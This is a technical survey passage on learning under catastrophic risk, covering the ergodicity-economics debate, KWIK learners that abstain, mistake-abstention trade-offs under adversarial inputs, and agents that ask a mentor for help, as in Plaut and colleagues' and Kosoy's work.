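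Peters offers a partial reply in the 2011 paper, where he complains that people can use the arbitrariness of utility to justify reckless behaviour. He is right, since someone whose utility is proportional to money will stake everything on the coin bet, and expected utility theory allows this. But calling that behaviour reckless makes a claim about what people should want, and the long-run theorem doesn't support any such claim.

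Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and those outcomes can be a person's wealth after 100 rounds of multiplication. The theory doesn't require anyone to receive the average. This seems to describe the theory correctly, although it doesn't justify the textbook passage that Peters and Gell-Mann quote.

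Doctor and colleagues also criticise an experiment that Peters cites as support. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder and colleagues (2021) found that people's choices fitted a nearly logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied and a nearly linear one when they added up, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues, discussing an early version of the paper, point out that only ten of the 312 rounds in each condition counted towards the payment, and that the analysis treated every round as if it were the only one. Multiplied amounts are also harder to judge, which could have made people more cautious. Even a flawless experiment of this kind would show how people choose, not how they should.

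The most hostile later response is Toda's *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023). Toda calculates the share of wealth an investor should put into a risky asset with expected return $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$ when a safe one returns $r$. The share is $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ under growth maximisation and $(\mu-r)/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ under expected utility for a person with risk aversion $\gamma$, so the two agree only at $\gamma=1$. With an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, maximising growth means investing 125% of one's wealth, which requires borrowing, while someone with $\gamma=2$ would invest 62.5%. Toda also asks what a person who earns, spends and saves over a lifetime should do according to ergodicity economics, and finds no answer in its literature. That is a serious gap, but Toda concedes that the growth rule makes a testable prediction about portfolios, which is hard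 to reconcile with the label "pseudoscience".

For catastrophic risks, the most relevant objection is a counterexample from Doctor and colleagues. A person with 10,000 dollars faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$. The average growth rate is higher under A because B's tiny factor outweighs everything else on the logarithmic scale. Yet A is certain to leave a thousandth of a cent, while B has a 99.97% chance of leaving 10 million dollars.

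Peters and Gell-Mann could answer that three rounds are too few for a time average to be meaningful, and that over 100,000 rounds B would almost certainly lead to disaster. They say that their methods offer little insight into one-off gambles. But the example is also a problem for logarithmic utility, which ranks the processes the same way as the time average does. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between a thousandth of a cent and practically nothing can matter more than the difference between a thousandth of a cent and 10 million dollars.

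## Can a learner avoid mistakes altogether by saying that it does not know?

When each of the ten models answers yes or no every day and one of them is always right, the halving algorithm can still cause up to three blackouts, because it has to answer even when the models disagree. If the company may decline to answer, then on a day when it declines, it buys enough reserve power to be safe either way. It takes one ordinary loss that day and finds out in the evening which models were right.

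The company can then avoid blackouts altogether by ignoring any model that has ever been wrong, acting when all the others agree, and buying reserves when they don't. Each disagreement reveals at least one wrong model, so there can be at most nine disagreements. The company's total loss is therefore at most nine ordinary losses, compared with up to three million for halving.

### Knowing what it knows

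Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, turned this idea into a general framework, known as KWIK. The learner starts with a class $H$ of possible rules and assumes that one of them is the true rule, an assumption called realizability. An opponent picks the true rule and all the inputs. Each round goes like this:

1. The learner sees an input.
2. It either predicts the correct value or says "I don't know".
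3. If it predicts, it must be within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure.
4. If it says "I don't know", it observes the correct value, possibly with noise.

In KWIK, the probability of a failed run may be at most $\delta$, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run. Good rounds can't make up for an error, as they can under a regret bound.

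Li and colleagues call the company's procedure the enumeration algorithm. For a finite class and noise-free answers, it says "I don't know" at most $|H|-1$ times, where $|H|$ is the number of rules. In one of their examples, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other regular is there to stop him. With 100 regulars, there are 9,900 possible pairs of fighter and peacemaker, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 9,899 times before she can predict every evening correctly. That is far fewer than the $2^{100}$ possible groups of guests.

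Some infinite classes are much easier. If the rule gives each input's distance from an unknown point in the plane, the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most three times, because three circles whose centres are not on one line meet in at most one point.

With noise, the learner has to average. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability of heads. The learner says "I don't know" for

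$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$$

flips and from then on predicts the share of heads it has seen. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, this takes 185 flips, and for an error of at most 0.01 it takes 18,445. If the coin stands for a daily risk of blackout and the company wants to know it to within one in a million, the formula gives 1.8 trillion flips. (The rule of three needs only three million trials, but it applies only if none of them goes wrong.)

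In the KWIK sense, the correct prediction for a coin is its probability of heads, not the result of the next flip. So a learner that correctly puts the risk of a blackout at 1% has not made a mistake if the blackout happens.

### What "I don't know" was for

Li and colleagues developed the framework for reinforcement learning, where a learner must find out how its actions change its situation. They treat this as a collection of coins, one for every combination of state, action and next state. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 coins. For an error of at most 0.1 on each coin and 95% confidence overall, the learner says "I don't know" at most about 194,000 times.

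Rmax, an earlier algorithm that they use as their model, tracks which of these probabilities it has estimated accurately and encourages the learner to visit the states where it hasn't. They illustrate the benefit with a driver who can take three routes and doesn't know what some features of the road cost. After driving the middle route at a cost of 13, the driver can work out that the bottom route is worse, but the data don't determine the cost of a feature on one segment of the top route. The driver provisionally assumes that this segment is free, tries the top route, and finds that it costs 12. If the driver had instead made a plausible guess, the estimate for the top route would have been 14, and the driver would have stayed on the middle route forever.

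So in its original use, "I don't know" is a reason for the learner to explore. This is an efficient response when a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, but the worst possible one in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A KWIK learner can recognize what it doesn't know, but whether that makes it safer depends on how it then acts.

### The price of never being wrong

For 1,000 rules, halving makes at most nine mistakes, whereas enumeration may abstain 999 times. For some classes, no KWIK learner can guarantee fewer abstentions than enumeration. Suppose that a control panel has 1,000 settings, exactly one of which shuts down the grid, and that each rule names a different setting as the dangerous one. A learner that must never be wrong cannot call a setting safe until it has seen what that setting does or found the dangerous one. If the dangerous setting comes up last, the learner abstains 999 times.

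Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this kind of class in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* to show how restrictive KWIK is. As with the single rotten kind of apple, an ordinary learner makes only one mistake, but that mistake is the shutdown. To be certain of avoiding it, the company has to accept the 999 abstentions.

A KWIK learner can abstain exponentially more often than an ordinary learner makes mistakes. Li and colleagues show this with rules that require several of $n$ conditions to hold at once. An ordinary learner makes at most $n+1$ mistakes on them, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions, ignoring constants.

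A KWIK learner does just as badly on the thresholds from the halving example. With a million candidates for the highest safe dose of a drug, halving makes at most 19 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999,999 times, because the opponent can always ask about the lowest dose whose safety is still in doubt. If the dose can be any real number, there is always another doubtful dose to ask about, and the learner may have to abstain forever.

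Whether this many abstentions is too many depends on the loss from each one. If each day on reserve power counts as one ordinary loss, 999 such days add up to a thousandth of the loss from a blackout.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to $k$ mistakes, and show that it then needs at most

$$(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$$

If the learner is allowed one mistake ($k=1$), it says "I don't know" at most $2\sqrt{|H|}$ times, or 63 times for 1,000 rules. On each input, the algorithm counts the remaining rules in the minority. If there are fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$, it predicts with the majority, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention removes at least $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules, so it abstains at most $\sqrt{|H|}$ times before the first mistake. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ rules. The algorithm then switches to enumeration, abstaining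 whenever the remaining rules disagree, which removes at least one rule each time.

They compare this to a well-known puzzle. Someone with two identical eggs wants to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With only one egg, the person would have to go up floor by floor. With two, they can take the first egg up several floors at a time until it breaks, then use the second to check the floors in between. The first egg's breaking corresponds to the learner's one mistake, and the floor-by-floor search corresponds to enumeration. The best strategy shortens the jumps as it goes up, and needs about $\sqrt{2n}$ drops for $n$ floors. Shortening the learner's jumps in the same way reduces its 63 "I don't know"s to about 45.

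This bound depends only on the number of rules, but some classes are easier than others of the same size. The control panel, for example, needs no abstentions once the learner may make one mistake. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found a measure that gives the exact number of abstentions for each class. It builds on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on a deterministic learner that must always answer.

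Their extended dimension is the largest number of rounds, counting both mistakes and abstentions, that an opponent can force on a learner with a budget of $k$ mistakes. They picture the opponent's strategy as a tree. Each node is an input, and from there one branch leads on from each possible mistake and another from an abstention. The learner can play optimally by looking ahead:

1. If all remaining rules agree, give their answer.
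2. If they disagree and the budget is used up, abstain.
3. Otherwise, work out the extended dimension of the rules that would be left after a wrong "yes", a wrong "no" and an abstention, and choose the response for which it is smallest.

No deterministic algorithm has a better worst case. Recursion gives the dimension for 1,000 threshold rules, and the table compares it with Sayedi and colleagues' bound.

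| Mistakes allowed | Bound on abstentions, any 1,000 rules | Mistakes and abstentions together, 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 22 | 12 |
| 9 | 19 | 9 |

The first mistake is by far the most useful, because it replaces more than 950 abstentions. But if that mistake is a blackout as bad as a million ordinary losses, the exchange lowers the total loss only when each abstention is as bad as more than about 1,050 ordinary losses. For a catastrophe that the company cannot accept under any circumstances, only the first row is relevant.

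A budget of $k$ mistakes also counts false alarms and missed warnings alike, and sometimes a learner can do better by separating them. Suppose a grid has 20 lines, and a blackout happens whenever any line from some unknown critical set is out of service. One of Sayedi and colleagues' algorithms says "safe" only if it knows that every line that is out is harmless. If exactly one line of unknown status is out and no line known to be critical is out, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts a blackout. It never misses a blackout. It raises at most ten false alarms, and each one reduces the limit of 20 abstentions by two. To learn from a false alarm, though, the company has to find out that the blackout would not have happened.

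### When no rule in the class is right

So far the true rule has always been in the class. Suppose instead that none of the ten models accounts for solar storms. On the day of a storm they may all predict that the grid is safe, and the company will act on that prediction. Enumeration can reveal that the class is wrong by ruling out every model, but it checks the models only on days when their predictions differ. When the class is wrong, KWIK's formal definition still limits the number of "I don't know"s but no longer requires accurate predictions. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

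Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner that abstains only finitely often cannot always avoid mistakes. They assume that the truth differs from some rule in the class on at most $l$ inputs. For some finite classes, such a learner must make at least $l$ mistakes, and for some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension $d$, it must make at least $l+d$.

A class with a single rule, "every day is safe", shows where the $l$ comes from. If the learner abstains only finitely often, it eventually calls some new kind of day safe, and the opponent can make that day one of the exceptions. A learner that suspects a single unknown exception must therefore either abstain on new inputs forever or accept one possible mistake.

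Noise causes a similar problem. Enumeration drops a rule after one wrong answer, so one incorrectly recorded day may eliminate the true rule and lead to confident mistakes later. Averaging prevents this but takes many more observations. To learn a linear function of $d$ variables, a KWIK learner needs to say "I don't know" $d$ times without noise and on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ times with noise, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten variables and an error of 0.1, the number rises from ten to about ten million.

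*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) describes a version of KWIK in which the observations can be noisy and the best rule in the class only has to be close to the truth. But the learner has to be given a limit on how far off that rule is, just as it has to be given the loss range $M$.

### Paying a fixed price to abstain

Regret bounds don't need a perfect rule, since they compare the learner with the best expert available. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, let both the learner and the experts abstain at a fixed cost $c$, while the loss from a prediction lies between 0 and 1. After an abstention, the learner doesn't see the correct answer. With $N$ experts, the regret of their algorithm is at most

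$$\sqrt{2(c^2+1)\,T\ln N}.$$

For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and $c=0.1$, this is about 216, or twice the figure for Hedge, which always sees the answer.

Cortes and colleagues point out that if the learner saw the answer in every round, KWIK would be a special case of their framework, with an infinite loss for an error and a finite loss for abstaining. But the regret bound is useless here. If an error has a loss of $M$ and an abstention has a loss of 1, dividing all losses by $M$ brings them into the required range, and multiplying the bound by $M$ again gives about 215 blackouts, a total loss that becomes infinite as $M$ does. KWIK can rule out errors because it assumes that a correct rule exists. A regret bound that doesn't assume this can't rule them out.

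Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, get a much better bound for yes-or-no predictions. Their learner always sees the answer, and only the learner can abstain, not the experts. It works like Hedge until the last step:

1. Add up the weights of the experts on each side, and let $p^*$ be the majority's share.
2. Abstain with probability $2(1-p^*)$, and otherwise give the majority's answer.

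If the experts are evenly split, the learner always abstains, and if they all agree, it never does. For $c$ below one half, regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{2(1-2c)},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With ten experts, this is 1.4 for $c=0.1$ and 58 for $c=0.49$, compared with 107 for Hedge over 10,000 rounds.

This is because abstaining adds less loss than guessing. When the experts' weights are evenly split, Hedge has an expected loss of 0.5, while the abstaining learner loses only $c$. In general, if experts with a share $r$ of the weight are wrong, Hedge has an expected loss of $r$, and abstaining reduces it by $(1-2c)$ times the smaller of $r$ and $1-r$. With the right learning rate, this reduction offsets the extra loss from overreacting to single rounds that makes Hedge's regret grow with $T$. The reduction is zero at $c=\frac12$, where the bound is the same as Hedge's.

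For the company, where an error has a loss of $M$ and an abstention has a loss of 1, the bound is about $1.15M$. So in expectation the company has at most 1.15 more blackouts than its best model would have caused, however long it operates. This is far below 107, and it holds even if every model is sometimes wrong.

It still doesn't make the company safe. Suppose that on the first day nine models predict that demand will stay within capacity, and the tenth, which is always right, predicts that it won't. The majority's share is 0.9, so the learner abstains with probability 20% and follows the nine with probability 80%. Enumeration would always abstain here. An algorithm that weighs the experts' predictions saves money on average by overruling a lone warning, because lone warnings are often wrong, but the company can take that risk only if it could withstand a blackout.

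### Inputs that an opponent inserts

A KWIK learner may have to abstain forever because an opponent chooses every input. In many applications, though, most inputs don't come from an opponent. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a model in which ordinary inputs are drawn independently from one "clean" distribution, and an opponent inserts as many others as it likes. The labels are always correct, but the learner doesn't know which inputs the opponent inserted. Mistakes count against the learner on every input, but abstentions count only on clean ones.

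The difficulty of a class now depends on its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which its rules can assign every combination of labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold rule labels a dose safe and a lower one unsafe. If the thresholds can be any real number, an opponent who chooses all the inputs can force unlimited mistakes on a learner that must always answer. But in this model, the learner can limit both mistakes and abstentions.

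The strongest results are in Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*. If the learner knows the clean distribution, their algorithm satisfies

$$\text{mistakes}\le\frac{d\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{clean abstentions}]\le\frac{2T}{\beta},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension and the user can choose any positive $\beta$. The limit on mistakes holds in every run and not just on average. With $d=1$ and $\beta=T=10{,}000$, the learner makes at most 32 mistakes and abstains on at most two clean inputs in expectation.

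The algorithm tracks its remaining uncertainty with a number. For thresholds, this number is $1+\beta u$, where $u$ is the probability that a clean input falls in the zone where the remaining rules disagree. For each input, the algorithm computes what the number would become under each possible label. If the number would stay above three quarters of its current value under both labels, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the number larger, so a mistake always reduces the number by at least a quarter. The number starts at $1+\beta$ and cannot fall below 1, which limits how many mistakes the algorithm can make.

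With thresholds, both labels can leave more than three quarters only when $u$ is below $1/\beta$, which is one in 10,000 in the example. Until then, the learner answers every query. An opponent who keeps inserting the midpoint of the uncertain zone can cause 14 mistakes before the learner first abstains. The learner's strategy is good for saving abstentions, but it puts the mistakes at the start, when the learner knows least.

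A smaller $\beta$ makes the learner more cautious, but it does not give a useful guarantee of zero mistakes. At $d=1$, the bound rules out all mistakes only if $\beta$ is below 1/3, and the limit on clean abstentions is then more than $6T$. The learner can abstain at most $T$ times, so that limit is vacuous.

If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, the trade-off is much worse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first sublinear guarantee for all classes of finite VC dimension, against an opponent who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues report that both mistakes and clean abstentions grew like $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proved that for some classes of VC dimension 1, the two together must grow at least like $\sqrt T$. Blanchard and colleagues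 closed this gap with a learner that can keep mistakes to the order of $T^\alpha$ and clean abstentions to the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$, for any $0 \le \alpha < 1$. No learner can do better for every class.

The lower bound relies on hiding the clean inputs. The opponent prepares many similar batches of hard questions and secretly picks one at random as the clean batch. The learner cannot tell the batches apart, so if it answers the hard questions, it makes mistakes in every batch, and if it abstains, it also abstains on the clean one. Over a million rounds, a learner that abstains on at most 100 clean inputs on average makes at least about ten mistakes on some class of VC dimension 1. To keep the number of mistakes constant as $T$ grows, it must abstain on a fixed fraction of clean inputs.

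All these results assume correct labels. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the model to noisy labels and describes itself as the first theoretical work to do so for classification.

### What happens while the learner abstains

Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with computer processors that predict which way a program will branch and start work before the branch is resolved. A wrong prediction wastes some computation. Abstaining means waiting, which is always safe and still reveals the right answer. Zhang and Chaudhuri have fraud detection and medical diagnosis in mind, where a person handles the cases on which the learner abstains. In *Reliable prediction*, the learner predicts how a human would answer a question, but collects training data instead when its prediction would be unreliable.

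In other settings, abstaining hides the answer, as with a discarded apple. An enumeration learner that never sees the answer cannot rule out any models, so it may abstain on the same question forever. Blanchard and colleagues show that against an opponent who fixes the inserted inputs in advance, their learner can keep essentially the same guarantee without seeing the answers when it abstains. But it has to learn from the rounds in which it predicts, and it updates its set of rules only after mistakes.

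Hidden answers can also make a learner abstain too much. Cortes and colleagues describe two experts who both predict on one half of the inputs. On the other half, the first abstains and the second predicts well. If the early inputs come from the half where both predict, and the second expert does badly there, a natural version of UCB starts to follow the first expert. It then abstains on the other half and never sees how well the second expert would have done, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. The paper's remedy is to record a loss of zero for the second expert when the answer is hidden. In experiments on ten datasets, with 2,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this performed almost as well as a learner that saw every answer. The correction is sensible when the loss from an error is at most 1, but it relies on optimism about untested predictions.

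Like Liaw and Plaut's regret bound, the KWIK guarantee does not count anything that goes wrong during an abstention. If buying reserve power fails to prevent a blackout one time in 1,000, the company with ten models has at most about a 0.9% chance of a blackout from its nine abstentions. With 1,000 models and 999 abstentions, the chance can reach 63%, even though the learner never makes a wrong prediction.

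## Can asking for help make the total chance of catastrophe vanish?

Suppose the company's learner can call an experienced grid engineer instead of buying reserve power. The engineer keeps the grid running that day, and the learner observes the engineer's actions. Plaut and colleagues asked how far such a mentor can protect a learner over a long run. Their learner may make mistakes, unlike a KWIK learner, as long as the chances of catastrophe from those mistakes add up to almost zero.

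In each round, the learner sees an input $x_t$, such as the weather and the demand for power. It then chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, in which case it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Regret is the gap between the mentor's chance of surviving all $T$ rounds, which is the product of the mentor's payoffs, and the learner's:

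$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor would have had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the learner has 95%, regret is 0.04. The learner never sees a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

Sublinear regret would be a useless guarantee here, because even a learner that is certain to cause a catastrophe would meet it. Total regret can't exceed 1, so that learner's average regret is at most $1/T$, which goes to zero as the run length $T$ grows. Plaut and colleagues therefore require subconstant regret, meaning that total regret itself goes to zero as $T$ grows. Regret can't fall during a run, since no later round can undo a risk already taken, but the learner knows $T$ from the start and takes more care in longer runs.

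### Learning from similar situations

A mentor is of little use if every answer applies only to the exact situation in which the learner asked. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor would take in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one the mentor would take here:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

With $L=1$, copying the mentor's action from a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

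This is not enough by itself. A learner can ask in a vanishing share of rounds and still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and a choice of two actions:

1. Divide the interval into many sections of equal width.
2. For each section, flip a coin to decide which action is perfectly safe there.
3. Let the other action's danger rise from zero at the section's edges to a peak in the middle, as steeply as $L$ allows.

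Both actions are safe at the edges, so the coin flips can be independent without violating local generalization. An answer in one section then contains no information about any other.

For example, let $L=1$ and let the learner ask 100 times in a million rounds. With 10,000 sections, the learner asks nothing in at least 9,900 of them, and it picks the wrong action there about half the time. A wrong action has an average danger of one in 40,000, but the learner takes about 495,000 of them, so the dangers add up to about 12.4. The survival probability is then about $e^{-12.4}$, or four in a million.

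There must be more sections than questions, or the learner can ask in every section. But if there are as many sections as rounds, the peaks are so low that a learner with $L=1$ survives with probability at least 61% even if it is wrong every time. Plaut and colleagues choose a number in between, the square root of the product of $T$ and the number of questions. The worst-case regret of any learner that asks a sublinear number of times then goes to 1 as $T$ grows, even if the learner knows $L$ and all the inputs in advance.

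### Limiting both the number of mistakes and their danger

The mentor in that example follows an arbitrary pattern of coin flips. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. If an opponent chooses every input, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension $d$. If the inputs are "smoothed", a finite VC dimension $d$ is enough. Smoothed means that the opponent chooses only the distribution each input is drawn from, and that no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely under it as under a uniform distribution.

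Their algorithm runs Hedge with policies as the experts. If the class is infinite, it uses a finite set of policies that approximates the class. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small probability $p$, ask the mentor and update the weights of all policies.
2. Otherwise, let Hedge propose an action.
3. Look for a stored situation close to the present one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is one, take that action.
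4. If there is none, ask the mentor and store the answer.

The random questions let Hedge discover its mistakes in familiar situations, where it would otherwise never ask.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the check in step 3 limits the danger of each one. For a single input feature, $d=L=1$ and a million rounds, the algorithm asks for help at random in one round out of ten and counts a situation as familiar if it is within 0.0001 of a stored one. Against an opponent, the constants in the proof allow about 3,000 mistakes, any of which could be fatal without the check. If the algorithm used the check but not Hedge, each of the million rounds could add a danger of one in 10,000, for a total of 100. With both, the total added danger is at most $3{,}000\times0.0001$, or about 30 percentage points above the mentor's risk.

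With $n$ input features, the regret and the expected number of questions are of order

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)},$$

leaving out logarithms and the factors $d$, $L$ and $1/\sigma$. The number of questions also grows with the range of the inputs. Regret goes to zero and so does the share of rounds with a question, which is what the negative result rules out for unrestricted mentors. The algorithm doesn't need to know $L$. Since it never sees payoffs, the same run also satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumption.

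In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues replace Hedge with any algorithm that learns well when it sees every answer. Against an opponent, one such algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes. If it sees only one answer in 32, it makes about 32 mistakes on average for each one it finds out about, or at most about $32d$ in total. The new version treats situations within 0.001 of each other as similar. For $d=L=1$ and a million rounds, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most 3.2%. The learner asks about 32,000 random questions and up to about 2,000 more in unfamiliar situations. Both the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe and the number of questions are much lower than for the earlier algorithm.

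With these values of $d$ and $L$, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and the share of rounds with a random question equals this bound. The table gives the bound for several run lengths.

| Input features | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^9$ | $T=10^{12}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |

With ten features and a million rounds, the learner has to ask for help in more than half of the rounds, and the guarantee still allows a 53% higher chance of catastrophe than the mentor's. Describing a power grid would take far more than ten features. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that recorded mentor decisions could replace many of the questions.

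Suppose the engineer disconnects a line whenever demand exceeds some level that the learner doesn't know. Such threshold rules have infinite Littlestone dimension, so the guarantees above don't cover them when an opponent picks the inputs. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for one input feature. It divides the range of inputs into small intervals, asks the engineer once in each, and copies that answer for later inputs in the same interval. When an interval has received many inputs, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again.

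The learner can be wrong only in an interval that contains the engineer's threshold. With 20,000 intervals, a million rounds and $L=1$, the algorithm splits an interval after 50 inputs, and each mistake has a danger of at most one in 20,000. So mistakes add at most 0.0025 before the first split, half as much before the next and so on, for a total of 0.005. The published bound is twice as large. The algorithm asks for help at most 100,000 times. It is still an open question whether some learner can handle every class of finite VC dimension against an opponent who chooses the inputs freely.

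### When actions change what happens next

So far the learner and the mentor have faced the same inputs, so a bad action could end the run but could not lead to a worse situation. Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to Markov decision processes, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends on the current state and action. Some actions may be irreversible, there are no resets, and the number of states may be infinite. The goal is now a high total reward, where each round's reward is between 0 and 1.

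Regret compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the learner. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, regret grows in every later round. The algorithm avoids this outcome by asking for help in the first round, because every situation is unfamiliar then.

The proof consists of three reductions:

1. An algorithm that learns from every answer becomes one that learns from a random sample of answers.
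2. Adding the familiarity check turns that algorithm into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change.

The last reduction is surprising, because a learner can avoid catastrophe in a particular environment and still earn nothing. It works because the algorithm's guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones that nobody had in mind when it ran. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that measure how likely the learner's actions are to lead to different states from the mentor's. If the total regret on such payoffs is at most $\delta$, then in any round the learner's chance of being in a given set of good states is at most $\delta$ below the mentor's. This difference reduces its reward by at most $\delta$ per round and $\delta T$ in total. The learner's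 choice of actions in the states it reaches adds a smaller term to this loss.

Since $\delta$ goes to zero, $\delta T$ is sublinear. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, up to logarithms and the same factors as before. For one feature and a million rounds, the learner loses about 32,000 units of reward compared with the mentor, out of a possible million. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states. It requires that the mentor's actions in similar states lead to similar distributions over next states, and that the learner fully observes the state.

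The subconstant guarantee from the simpler model was necessary here because if $\delta$ were a constant, such as 0.1, the learner could lose a tenth of the maximum reward no matter how long it ran.

### Bayesian learners that ask

Other researchers use Bayesian inference to decide when to ask. The learner starts with a list of possible environments and updates their probabilities, so it needs no measure of similarity. But the list must include the true environment, and the calculations must be feasible. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter applied this approach to a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Plaut and colleagues say the agent's reward guarantee doesn't count earlier irreversible errors.

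Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* does count such errors. It considers a finite number $N$ of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor, as Kosoy calls the mentor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with at least some small probability. The learner proceeds like this:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and plan to follow its best policy.
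2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that is still in play. If so, take it, and otherwise let the advisor act.
3. Update the probabilities after each observation, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

As long as the learner has not discarded the true hypothesis, it takes only actions that the advisor might take, and these are safe by assumption. The regret bound accounts for the small chance that the learner discards the true hypothesis by mistake.

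In Kosoy's setting, later rewards count for less. For an effective horizon of $H$ rounds, the regret is of order $H^{3/4}$, and with high probability the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. For a horizon of a million rounds, that gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, leaving out factors that include $N^{3/2}$. The number of delegations is a thousand times smaller than the number of questions in the earlier example with one feature. A learner that only has to rule out a finite list of hypotheses needs far fewer answers than one that must cover a whole range of inputs.

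Kosoy's learner can also do much better than its advisor. Suppose every action is safe but only one is profitable, and the advisor picks at random. Kosoy's learner finds the profitable action and sticks to it. The regret bounds of Plaut and colleagues guarantee only about as much reward as the advisor gets.

### When waiting is dangerous

Sometimes a catastrophe is already developing. Suppose a transformer is overheating and has a 1% chance of exploding every hour until someone fixes it. An engineer who tries repairs at random, with a 0.2% chance of success per hour, has only about a 17% chance of saving it. Someone who could complete the repair in five hours would have a 95% chance.

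This engineer doesn't meet Kosoy's original conditions, because every hour spent on anything but the best repair destroys some long-term value. In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, Kosoy relaxes those conditions by dividing states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In a dangerous state, where the catastrophe is still impending, the advisor may lose some value while looking for a solution. The advisor has to meet the strict condition only once the danger is over.

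The regret bound then depends on how often the catastrophe occurs and how long the best policy needs to prevent it. In Kosoy's example, the learner prevents the catastrophe with probability close to 1, while the advisor alone fails with probability close to 1. The learner can do this only if the danger per round is low enough for it to find the solution in time. Asking the advisor is no longer a safe fallback in this setting, since the transformer may explode while the learner waits.

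### A mentor who is always available and almost always right

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor answers every question immediately. At one decision per second, a million rounds take less than twelve days. With one input feature, the mentor would get a question about every half minute, day and night. Over a billion rounds, or 32 years, the rate would fall to one question every three minutes. If nobody answers, the learner has to act on its own or do nothing, and doing nothing is safe only in some settings.

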